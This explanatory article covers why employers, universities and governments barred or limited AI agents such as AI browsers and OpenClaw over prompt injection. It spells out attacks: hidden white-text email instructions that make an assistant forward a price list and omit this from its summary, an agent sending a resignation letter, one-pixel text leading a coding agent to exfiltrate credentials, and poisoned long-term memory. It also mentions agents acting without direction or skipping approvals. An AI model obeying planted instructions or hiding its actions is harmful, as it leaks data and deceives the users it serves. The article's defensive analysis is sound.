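# Workplace bans and limits on AI agents over prompt injection

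## How prompt injection threatens an organisation that uses AI agents

An AI agent, or agentic tool, is software that uses a language model to take actions for a person, such as sending email, running commands or buying things. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read, and the agent carries them out as if they had come from its user. Security specialists call the attack indirect when the instructions are in outside content such as a web page, an email or a shared file. An attacker using this method needs no password or access to the company's systems. Since late 2025, companies, banks and governments have barred or limited agents at work, and prompt injection is one of the documented reasons.

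### From answering to acting

A chatbot that only answers questions can be wrong or expose whatever its users paste into it, but nothing further happens until a person acts on the answer. An agent can act without waiting for a person, and how much it can do depends on what its user has connected to it.

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in assistant. According to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*, the research firm Gartner defines it by two features: a sidebar that can summarise, search or translate the page on screen, and the ability to move around websites and complete transactions by itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, released in October 2025, had both. Its agent looked at pages, clicked and typed inside the user's own browser, including on sites where the user was already logged in. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Lack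 of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that people trust browsers with their bank accounts and health records, and that a built-in agent gets the same data and credentials.

Ordinary browsers limit what a malicious page can do through the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content. A person can still copy an account number from one tab to another, and so can an agent with similar access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven AI browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* and found that the agents' access across sites varied widely. Where agents had broad access, planted text could get them to bypass the policy. In the University of Washington's account of the study, Kohlbrenner compares this to tricking a person, but adds that agents still fall for things that people would not.

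A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads and edits the files in a programmer's project, runs commands and looks things up on the web. The project's folders often hold passwords and access keys as well as code.

OpenClaw has a wider reach than either, because it runs on the user's own computer and can work with whatever the user gives it access to. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as free, open-source software, and it was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. The user links it to a separate language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and gives it orders through a messaging app. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes forwarding it some voice memos to transcribe. It downloaded and installed transcription software, transcribed the memos and saved the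 text to the desktop. Other users had it send email, manage calendars and check them in for flights. It can load "skills", which are add-ons that other users write and publish, and it can work while the user is asleep.

OpenClaw spread fast. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, it gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours on GitHub, a code-sharing site where a star works roughly like a bookmark. By early March 2026 it had 247,000. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said it was good that hobbyists were trying it first, because everyone would learn a lot before a large company tried it. But some hobbyists have work laptops, and they could bring the agent into their employers' systems that way.

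### Why no patch closes the gap

A language model processes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), and predicts what should come next. Developers can label some of the text as outside material and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This usually works, but nothing in the model's design prevents it from following those instructions anyway.

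The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, as he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example in the name field, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot run that text whatever it contains.

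David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference, but a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into misusing them. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts that they can fully fix a language model, and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and to keep language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group makes the same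 point in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), comparing an AI application to a set of pipes that can rearrange themselves according to what flows through them.

Unlike prompt injection, an ordinary software flaw in OpenClaw was in a specific part of the code, which developers could rewrite. SecurityWeek reports that in January 2026 the project patched the flaw, which could let an outsider run code on a user's machine after one click. Researchers soon found the patch incomplete, and another release quickly followed.

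Vendors fix individual prompt injection attacks. Willison lists fourteen on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others between April 2023 and February 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all attacks of this type. They usually did so by closing the route through which data left. The models still tended to follow planted text, so attackers could exploit them again if they found another route.

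There is some disagreement about how much better training can help. Steinberger, in *State of the Claw*, maintains that stronger models now cope better with text from websites and email when the software marks it as untrusted, though he accepts that repeated, unrestricted contact with an agent still gives attackers openings. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI reports steady hardening but still expects that the problem, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". These views are compatible with David C's argument, which is about the lack of a guarantee and would still hold if far fewer attacks succeeded. An agent that resists nearly every attack may be safe enough to sort newsletters but not to move money.

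### One email, step by step

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department has connected an assistant to a work mailbox, with permission to read, search and send.

1. An outsider emails the employee. The visible text asks about a delivery date. Underneath, in white letters on a white background, a further sentence tells the assistant to find the latest supplier price list, forward it to a certain address and leave this out of any summary.
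2. The email sits in the inbox. It carries no virus and no attachment, so a filter that looks for malicious software has nothing to find.
3. Next morning the employee asks for a summary of unread messages. The assistant fetches them and puts their full text, white letters included, into the model's input beside the employee's request.
4. The model now has two requests in front of it, one from the employee and one from a stranger. It may ignore the second. It may also act on both.
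5. If it acts on both, it searches the mailbox, finds the price list and forwards it. To the mail server this looks like an authorised user sending an attachment, because the assistant works through the employee's own account.
6. The employee receives a tidy summary with a line about a delivery date.

OpenAI gives a very similar hypothetical, with tax documents in place of the price list. It also published a case from its own testing. The company had trained a model to find injections that worked on Atlas, and this model planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the exploit to harden Atlas further.

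The theft requires three conditions, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Here the price list is the private data, the stranger's email is the untrusted content, and the permission to send email allows outside communication. An ordinary mailbox supplies all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, although outside communication is harder to block than it looks. An assistant that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from the web or show the employee a link, and either can carry stolen text inside the web address.

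Coding agents meet the same conditions. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The instructions were hidden in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as a technical guide. They led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

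The trifecta tests for the risk of theft, which is only part of the danger. The resignation letter, for example, disclosed no secret. If an agent has permission to delete files or make payments, untrusted content is enough to make it do harm. OpenClaw also keeps notes about its user and its own role in files that it can rewrite. Brauchler warns that an attacker who gets text into those files can influence the agent permanently.

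### What an employer can restrict, and what it gives up

Employers have six main restrictions to choose from. They act at different points in the purchasing example.

| Restriction | What it stops in the example | What useful work it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on installing | The assistant never reaches the mailbox, so the hidden sentence does nothing | Everything the agent could do, including low-risk tasks |
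| Network block | The assistant cannot contact its supplier or its model from the company network | The same, and any approved service at the same web address |
| Prior approval | Nothing directly; a reviewer can refuse the combination of reading, searching and sending | Time, and most of the experiments that staff would try on their own |
| Isolated test machine | The assistant may obey the stranger, but finds no real price list | Any task that needs real mail or real files |
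| Reduced permissions | The forwarding, if the assistant may read but not send | Replies, bookings and anything else that needs the missing permission |
| Human confirmation | The forwarding, if the employee reads the request and refuses it | Unattended work, and some of the employee's attention |

Bans and blocks are hard to aim at AI agents, partly because the products change. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. A company rule that named only Atlas would now ban a discontinued product and miss the functions that continue in its replacements. OpenClaw is hard to block on a network because it runs on the employee's machine and sends its requests to whichever model the employee has chosen. Blocking those requests may also block a chatbot the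 employer has approved. A block on the office network also doesn't affect a home computer that is logged in to the work mailbox.

A review of an AI agent can be out of date the next day, because users can change what the tool does. Each skill that a user adds to OpenClaw gives it new abilities and often new sources of outside text. Brauchler's colleagues found some skills that gave a remote attacker command-line access to the machine. If an organisation approves the program but leaves staff free to add skills, they can add ones that nobody has reviewed.

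People easily confuse an isolated test machine with a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer where a program can run without touching the rest. The test machine protects the price list because the list is stored elsewhere. A sandbox protects the computer, but Brauchler points out that the data is as exposed as before if the sandboxed assistant can still access the employee's mailbox. OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default.

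Reducing an agent's permissions leaves the most design choices, and specialists disagree about them. *Prompt injection*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, recommends a "reader agent" that has no tools. It reads the untrusted email and passes a summary to the main agent, which does have tools. Brauchler objects that the summary can carry the injected instructions with it. He would have the reader answer only true or false to a question such as whether an email is urgent, and have conventional code check that it returned nothing else. The worst an attacker could then do is get an email wrongly marked as urgent. That guarantee is real, but the design couldn't give the employee in the purchasing example the summary they asked for. Brauchler, whose firm sells this sort of design work, writes that the right controls can deal with prompt injection "once and for all". David C would tell whoever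 owns the risk to expect some of it to remain. Brauchler has the stronger case for tasks as narrow as flagging urgent email, but most of what people want from an assistant is broader than that.

There are easier ways to reduce the risk. OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites that a task did not require, and to avoid open-ended instructions, such as to review their email and do whatever was needed. But someone has to decide on each permission, and the permissions an agent needs change from task to task. In a May 2026 paper from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, Yuhao Wu and colleagues argue that conventional permission systems are inadequate for agents, and propose a model that predicts what a user would allow.

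Requiring human confirmation puts a person between the model and its actions, as there was with the chatbot. Atlas asked before it sent an email or completed a purchase, and in the purchasing example the employee would have seen a request to send a price list to an unknown address. The safeguard only covers actions that trigger a request, and sending data out inside the address of an image may not trigger one. It also depends on people continuing to read what they approve, and it makes an agent that works overnight much less appealing. Some suppliers are reducing these checks. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which Claude Code asks for approval far less often, the default on several of its plans.

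### What an organisation may mean by "security"

Organisations that restrict an agent often give a one-word reason, usually "security", which can cover many risks. Goldman's article on OpenClaw mentions data leaks, unintended commands, malware and prompt injection, and Shea-Blymyer adds permissions that a user has mistakenly set too broadly. Some of these can happen without an attacker. In February 2026, for example, a computer science student, Jack Luo, told reporters that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating-site profile for him and begun screening matches without his explicit direction. An employer may also have an unstated commercial interest, such as selling a competing agent or having paid for one.

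The reason for a restriction affects how long it should last. A patch can fix a software flaw within days. A new contract, or a version that runs on the company's own servers, may settle concerns about where a supplier stores company data. Erratic behaviour should become less of a problem as models improve. If David C is right, a restriction based on prompt injection has no such end and would more plausibly turn into permanent conditions on what the agent is allowed to access. A restriction that protects the employer's own product could stay in place however much the technology improves.

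It also matters who supplied the reason. A stated reason comes from the organisation itself, in a memo, a public notice or the words of a named executive, while an attributed reason comes from a reporter or an outside expert. News reports tend to mix the two. For example, an article might report that a bank has barred a tool, then quote a consultant on prompt injection. The consultant may be right about the danger, but the quotation is not evidence of the bank's reason. Stated reasons also need some caution, since an organisation can give whichever reason is easiest to defend.

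## Gartner's advice to block AI browsers, and governments' advice to limit agents

On 1 December 2025 the technology research and advisory firm Gartner issued a note to its clients titled "Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now". The analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote it for chief information security officers. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes the note's central advice, that these officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Gartner's advice is not binding. Over the next six months, government agencies in the UK, the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Singapore recommended limiting what agents can access instead of blocking them.

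### The risks on Gartner's list

The analysts named Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas as examples of AI browsers. Decision Marketing reports that their definition stressed the ability to complete tasks on websites where the user is already logged in. This ability matters because an attacker would find little to steal, and no account to misuse, in a browser that could act only on public pages.

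Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists six scenarios from the note. The first is indirect prompt injection, and another is the theft of a login after a phishing site deceives the browser. The other four need no attacker. An agent might make a mistake because of its own "inaccurate reasoning", or an expensive mistake with company money, such as booking the wrong flights. Employees might have the browser complete their compulsory security training for them, and sensitive data might leave the company for the cloud service that does the AI processing.

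Xu also argued for a block in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, which never uses the term "prompt injection". The first risk the article discusses is sensitive data leaking to suppliers, though Xu also warned that AI browsers can be tricked into visiting phishing sites and may have undiscovered vulnerabilities. An employer that cites Gartner as its reason for a block may therefore have been worried about a risk other than prompt injection.

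The analysts allowed for pilot projects. Arnott, in *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*, a post for the data security company Forcepoint, writes that they described ways to reduce the risks for organisations willing to accept more risk. An employer would first assess the cloud service behind the browser and, if it was acceptable, teach staff that anything on their screen might be sent to it. Xu's article adds further conditions, which relate to the listed risks as follows.

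| Risk | How it could happen | What Xu advised for a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Planted text leads the agent into actions the user never asked for | Nothing specific to it; the general limits on tasks and data apply |
| Mistakes by the agent | It books the wrong flight or fills in a form incorrectly | Choose users who know AI well, and have them watch the browser and stop it if it behaves erratically |
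| Stolen credentials | A phishing site deceives the browser into giving up a work login | The same supervision, on low-risk tasks only |
| Data leaving the organisation | The sidebar sends open tabs or browsing history to the supplier's cloud service | Review that service, turn off data retention and keep highly sensitive tabs closed |
| Skipped training | An employee has the browser complete the annual security course | Forbid it in the acceptable use policy |

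Xu's advice is most specific about data, where an employer can change a setting or tell staff to close a tab. Against prompt injection, the pilot relies on keeping the browser away from sensitive data and critical applications, which limits the damage from a successful attack but does not make one less likely.

Some specialists TechNewsWorld interviewed doubted that employers could manage even the first step. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security software company, said that suppliers will not let customers audit a model's inner workings or how it processes prompts. Akhil Verghese, who runs the AI consultancy Krazimo, pointed out that the terms of service may change after the review. Even a full audit could show where the data goes but, if David C is right about language models, could not guarantee that the model will always ignore planted text.

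### How long Gartner expected a block to last

The analysts expected a long wait, despite the words "for now" in the note's title. Thurrott's *Gartner*, a news article on the note, quotes them as saying that just understanding the potential risks would take "years, not months". They also thought the risks were unlikely ever to be eliminated entirely, because agents would keep making mistakes. Organisations with a low tolerance for risk, they said, might need to keep their blocks for longer. Xu advised running pilots "only when the technology becomes more secure and reliable", but named no test or threshold for this, so two companies could follow the advice and lift their blocks years apart.

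Gartner does not appear to have publicly revised the note in 2026, but its advice on other agents shifted during the year. According to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), Gartner called OpenClaw's security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default" in an early advisory. By May, Gartner was teaching clients how to use the tool. Its Chinese-language webinar *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026) (roughly, "Security risks of AI agents and OpenClaw, and how to defend against them") includes a part on using OpenClaw safely, and Gartner's description of it mentions employees' increasingly urgent demand for the tool.

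On 26 May Gartner (2026) warned companies against applying the same rules to every agent. Its analyst Shiva Varma said that companies' governance fails because they treat agents as "either locked down or fully trusted". According to Varma, restricting a simple agent too much slows work and pushes staff to develop their own tools out of sight, while restricting an autonomous one too little creates security and compliance risks. Gartner also predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after something has gone wrong. Gartner did not explain in the announcement how it reached that figure.

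Varma instead proposed sorting agents into four levels. A first-level agent only reads defined sources and shows the result to the person who asked. A second-level agent drafts or recommends, and a person carries out the action. A third-level agent acts only after a person approves each action, and a fourth-level agent acts by itself within set limits. Varma was talking about agents in general and did not withdraw the advice on browsers. Still, a company that applied these levels to an AI browser might well allow the sidebar on selected pages and turn off the agent, whereas the December note's advice was to block the whole product.

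### Few organisations have published a block

Few organisations have publicly announced that they blocked AI browsers, and the advice to block them does not show that others did. Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* records the clearest case, a February 2026 decision that bars staff from installing or using the three browsers on the university's computers, tablets or mobile devices. The ban also covers private devices when people use them for work through the university's network, cloud services or remote connections. The university's stated reason is that the risks, taken together, are "incompatible with the requirements for information security, data protection (GDPR)" and responsible information management. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

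The university exempted standalone AI services if the user chooses what to enter and the service cannot directly access the browser, files or internal systems. It therefore objected to the access that AI browsers have. A chatbot in an ordinary browser tab falls outside the ban, even if the same company makes a banned browser.

In October 2025, before Gartner's note, a US school district, PCCS, asked staff to make sure that Atlas, Comet and similar browsers were not on any school device. It also told teachers who bring their own devices not to use these browsers for school business. One reason was that the district had a data privacy agreement with Google that covered Chrome and met the requirements of FERPA, the US law on student records, but had no such agreement with the makers of the new browsers. The district also wanted teachers to remind students that the new features "can easily be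 tricked into stealing their personal information". This roughly describes prompt injection, a risk that a privacy agreement would not remove.

Some organizations may block AI browsers under policies that don't mention AI. The University of South Dakota's *Unsupported Web Browsers Policy* covers browsers that bypass security controls or that the university cannot manage, and the university blocks unsupported browsers on all the devices it owns. Under such a rule, a new AI browser is blocked unless the IT department decides to support it. Because the policy is about browsers in general, it should not be counted as a response to prompt injection.

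Other universities stopped short of a ban:

- The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* directs people to university-approved tools when their work calls for an agent, which is conditional approval.
- Under the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* guidelines, people may not use an unapproved agentic browser with Canvas, the online course platform, and must consult the IT department before using one with a university account.
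- In Bridgewater State University's *ALL USERS*, a help page on Comet, the IT department writes that Comet is "not an approved browser" and that it will not support it. It then explains how to install Comet more safely, by declining to import saved passwords and other data from an existing browser.
- The University of Toronto's *AI on autopilot* contains a warning that one successful attack could open all of a person's online accounts, followed by advice on safer use.
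- The University of Hong Kong's *Gartner* (2025) is a notice in which the data protection office passed on Gartner's advice.

All of these institutions could be counted as having responded to AI browsers, but only Mid Sweden and PCCS told people outright not to use them for work. All of them are also schools or universities. Universities tend to put their IT rules on public web pages, where students can find them, while companies usually keep theirs on internal systems. The shortage of company notices is therefore weak evidence of whether many or few of Gartner's clients have blocked AI browsers.

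### The argument over enforcement

The sharpest criticism of the note was that employers could not enforce a block. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the block "a futile attempt to police a technology" that had already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that "blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies". He preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser and then adopt some of the browsers under supervision.

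Thurrott pointed out that Gartner's definition of an AI browser also covered Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows and already had an AI sidebar and agentic features. Google was hurrying to add agentic features to Chrome, by far the most popular browser. An employer can block Comet with little disruption because few people depend on it. Blocking Edge and Chrome would take away the browsers many offices rely on, so in practice an employer would have to keep them and turn off the AI features. That is possible only if the supplier provides a switch, and someone has to check after each update that the switch still works.

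Personal devices also make bans harder to enforce. Randolph Barr, the security chief at the software company Cequence Security, expected people to try AI browsers at home and then start using them at work, through their own laptops or through features that synchronise a browser across devices. Mid Sweden's ban covers private devices, but a university has limited means of seeing what runs on a lecturer's own computer. Two weeks before Gartner's note, a security specialist named Rebholz suggested in IT Brew's *With AI browsers IT pros consider a severe strategy block* (2025) that organisations allow access to their most sensitive information, including email and workplace chat, only from approved and monitored company devices. The employer then does not have to recognise every AI browser, because an unapproved laptop cannot open the mailbox with any browser.

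Supporters of the block replied that even a temporary one was useful. Arnott argued that there were only a handful of AI browsers on the market, so an employer could safely stop staff downloading them while it decided on a policy. Xu gave the example of a critical vulnerability in Atlas, found within days of its launch, that could have given outsiders access to users' accounts. A company that had blocked Atlas for its first few weeks would not have been exposed to it. Thurrott's article, which sides with Gartner, observes that no AI browser in late 2025 was good at automating tasks, so employees were not giving up much.

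Both sides have a point, but about different periods. A short block on a few new products caused little disruption, gave employers time to assess them, and protected against flaws that a supplier can patch. Blocking became less useful as the features spread and OpenAI moved Atlas's functions into other products.

Xu's article already points towards the critics' position. Xu advised companies to experiment only with tools they already trust, and suggested that Edge would be attractive to those that keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365. This advice makes sense if the worry is data going to an unfamiliar supplier, because Microsoft already holds the data. It does much less about prompt injection, because an agent in Edge reads the same web pages as an agent in Comet, including any text a stranger has planted in them.

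### What government agencies told organisations to limit

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre appeared on 8 December 2025, a week after Gartner's note. It is written for security professionals, and most of its advice is about designing systems that use language models. It does not mention AI browsers. David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", so the advice is about limiting damage. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool connected to it, and to use ordinary software to set fixed limits on what the model can do. The article also recommends logging the model's activity, because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and failed ones may appear in the logs before one succeeds.

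David C suggests, drawing on an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. A stranger who writes a web page has no right to send email from the reader's account, so an agent that has just read the page should not be able to either. An AI browser built on this principle could still summarise the page, but it could not then use what it had read to act in the user's logged-in accounts, which is much of what people want the agent for.

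David C leaves each organisation to judge which of its systems cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and does not recommend any bans. David C also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. That warning would apply to an employer that lifted a block because it had bought such a product.

The broadest official advice came on 1 May 2026 from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, together with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the US National Security Agency (NCSC-NZ, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). In the full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies tell organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use agents only for "low-risk and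 non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest looking at other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

The agencies treat prompt injection as one danger among many in this guidance. They sort the risks under five headings (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability), none of which is specific to injection. They give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and they note that a web search can bring planted text into an agent's input. In their main example of excessive privilege, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

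The agencies do not recommend a ban, and they expect organisations to expand an agent's access in stages as they gain experience with it. Read literally, though, their limit on tasks would usually rule out an assistant connected to an ordinary work mailbox, since most mailboxes hold something sensitive. They also recommend human approval for "high stakes actions", which is not entirely consistent with the limit, because an agent confined to low-risk tasks should never reach such actions. The most likely explanation is that the agencies know many organisations will go further than advised, since they open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

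In practice, the agencies and Gartner were closer than the words "block" and "adopt" suggest, because Gartner's pilots were also for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. The main difference is that Gartner advised organisations to keep AI browsers out until they have a reason to let one in, while the agencies' advice allows them to start at once with something harmless. Neither gave an end date, though the agencies told organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from agents until security practices, testing methods and standards mature. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk limit, this time for individuals, after an incident that it connected with agents pursuing a goal in ways their users did not intend, a concern that better resistance to prompt injection would not resolve on its own.

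On 14 May 2026 Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published its *Case Study* (2026) on the responsible use of a single agent, OpenClaw. China had published its own OpenClaw security guidance in March. IMDA drew on the experience of government bodies and companies that had experimented with the agent, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It advises organisations not to use the open-source version in mission-critical environments, including core production systems and any system that handles sensitive data. It also advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work device that contains sensitive data, giving it administrator rights or creating one "all-powerful" agent with access to everything. IMDA says a person should approve payments, deletions of critical data and messages sent outside on the organisation's behalf.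 It wants software to enforce that approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask.

IMDA warns about ordinary software flaws as well as planted text. It cites more than 400 reported OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April 2026, over 100 of them high in severity and more than 10 critical. Patches can fix those, and IMDA tells users to install them promptly. Its example of prompt injection is harder to fix because OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory. An attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable and goes unnoticed. When the agent later prepares a financial report, it follows both and sends the data out. IMDA recommends testing an agent's safeguards against indirect injection before using it, and rebuilding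 its environment from a clean copy after a compromise, since a restart may leave the planted instructions in place.

IMDA presents its advice on such agents as support for "safe and responsible experimentation", not as a call to ban them: "The aim is not to avoid them". Some press coverage made the advice sound harsher. The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026) describes the publication as IMDA's first formal warning about OpenClaw and attributes the phrase "running amok" to the authority, though it does not appear in the case study.

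Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) repeated most of IMDA's limits more briefly, with separate lists for individuals and organisations. The agency also told companies that might switch to a variant such as NanoClaw or Nvidia's NemoClaw to verify that it meets their own security requirements, because safeguards for agents of every kind are still maturing.

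## Technology companies that barred OpenClaw in February 2026

Three of South Korea's best-known technology companies told their staff not to use OpenClaw at work: Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine; Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk; and Danggeun, known abroad as Karrot, which runs a marketplace for second-hand goods. News of their notices came out on 8 and 9 February 2026. According to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026), the companies sent the notices to all employees, including developers, and were the first in Korea to formally announce a ban on a particular AI tool since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier.

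### What the notices covered

Of the three companies, only Kakao's wording is public. A representative told Seo that the company had restricted OpenClaw "on our internal network and work devices". This doesn't include an employee's own computer at home, even one logged in to a work account, though another company policy may cover it.

Less is known about Naver and Danggeun. Seo wrote only that both were reportedly blocking access to OpenClaw and its use inside their organisations. Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* adds that Danggeun blocked Moltbook, a social network promoted as a place for OpenClaw agents.

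| Company | What it restricted | Reason it gave in public |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Use of OpenClaw on the internal network and work devices | To protect the company's information assets |
| Naver | Use of OpenClaw inside the company, reportedly with access blocked | None reported |
| Danggeun (Karrot) | Use of OpenClaw inside the company, with access to OpenClaw and Moltbook blocked | None reported |

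None of the reports explains how the blocks worked. If a company blocked only OpenClaw's website, copies that staff had already installed would have kept working, so the ban would have depended largely on employees obeying the notice.

### Kakao's reason and the reasons others supplied

None of the three companies publicly named prompt injection. Kakao's "information assets" could mean source code, customer records or passwords, and the phrase does not indicate how Kakao thought it might lose them. Malicious instructions in an email could make an agent send them to a stranger. The assets could also leak through an ordinary software flaw or a misconfigured setting, or because OpenClaw sends data to another company's language model in normal use.

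Reporters and outside experts were more specific. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You*, published on 9 February, listed indirect prompt injection among the ways OpenClaw had reportedly leaked personal and financial information. It also mentioned exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another) and the limits of security in a project started by one person. The newspaper did not attribute any of this to Naver, Kakao or Danggeun.

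Bizhankook cited the network company Cisco, which had called OpenClaw close to a "nightmare" for security. One of Cisco's concerns was that an agent with access to the whole system could leak confidential files through channels that companies' monitoring software would struggle to detect. Security tools have difficulty recognising that a prompt works as a command. The purchasing example is similar, because the mail server could detect only an authorised user sending an attachment. Bizhankook also wrote that the companies had judged their security systems insufficient to control agents, but it quoted nobody from the companies saying so, so this is probably the outlet's interpretation.

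Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* gives a different explanation. It cites unnamed industry figures who said the companies were acting pre-emptively to reduce regulatory and operational risk by keeping internal material from being used to train someone else's AI model. If that was the main worry, a contract forbidding training on company data would largely resolve it, and prompt injection would hardly matter.

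Of the measures in the Korean notices, Danggeun's block on Moltbook comes closest to a defense against prompt injection, because it keeps agents from reading text that strangers post there. Danggeun did not explain its choice. Digital Watch mentions that researchers at the security firm Wiz had just found flaws in agents linked to OpenClaw that exposed personal information, which would also be reason enough for a cautious IT department to block the site.

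### The software flaw that became public a week earlier

The companies may also have been reacting to a bug that the US government's vulnerability database listed on 1 February in NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026). A malicious link could make OpenClaw's control page send its access token to an attacker, who could then take over the agent and run commands on the user's computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the bug's severity 8.8 out of 10. Users who had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own machine were also exposed, because their own browser opened the connection to the attacker.

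The fix was already available when Kakao issued its notice. GitLab lists version 2026.1.29, released at the end of January, as the version that fixes the flaw. The notice, as Bizhankook quotes it, uses the name OpenClaw and gives the earlier names in brackets. The project settled on that name on 29 January, so Kakao can't have issued this wording before then.

An organisation worried only about this bug could respond without banning OpenClaw. On 4 February the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) advised users to update, to replace their tokens and passwords if they had visited untrusted sites with an old version, and to check their logs for commands they had not given. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation and did not tell anyone to stop using OpenClaw.

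A company might still prefer a ban, since it cannot easily tell whether employees have updated a program they installed themselves. The flaw may well have led companies to issue their notices sooner. But the Korean reports do not name the flaw, so the only evidence for this is the timing, which other events fit just as well. For example, China's industry ministry warned on 5 February about badly configured OpenClaw installations.

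A company that banned OpenClaw only because of this bug could have lifted the ban within weeks, once its IT department had confirmed that staff were using the fixed version. Prompt injection has no such fix. *why trying to secure openclaw is ridiculous*, a post by the security vendor Aikido, calls it unfixable as long as agents must process untrusted content to be useful.

In practice the difference is smaller, because OpenClaw kept having new flaws, as IMDA's count showed. An employer that wanted a long period without new flaws before lifting its ban would still have been waiting in late April. But better engineering could produce such a period, and the employer could also switch to a more carefully built agent.

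### The case for building and testing

Interest in OpenClaw remained strong in South Korea despite the bans. Kim Sunghoon, chief executive of the Korean AI company Upstage, wrote on social media of feeling "surprise, fear, and excitement" after using it for a week. Kim concluded that people should approach the technology cautiously but "test and build as much as we can", according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper also reported that the Mac mini, a small Apple desktop popular for running OpenClaw, had sold out at major Korean online shops, and that Apple's own site listed a wait of more than a month.

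Digital Watch describes people buying separate devices just for OpenClaw. It also describes a Korean community on X, with more than 1,800 members, that shared advice, including ways to reduce the risks.

Kim's position and Kakao's conflict less than the word "ban" suggests. A developer who runs OpenClaw at home on a spare computer, with no work accounts, complies with the notice as Kakao described it and doesn't put company information at risk. If the developer connects a work mailbox, using a spare computer no longer protects that information.

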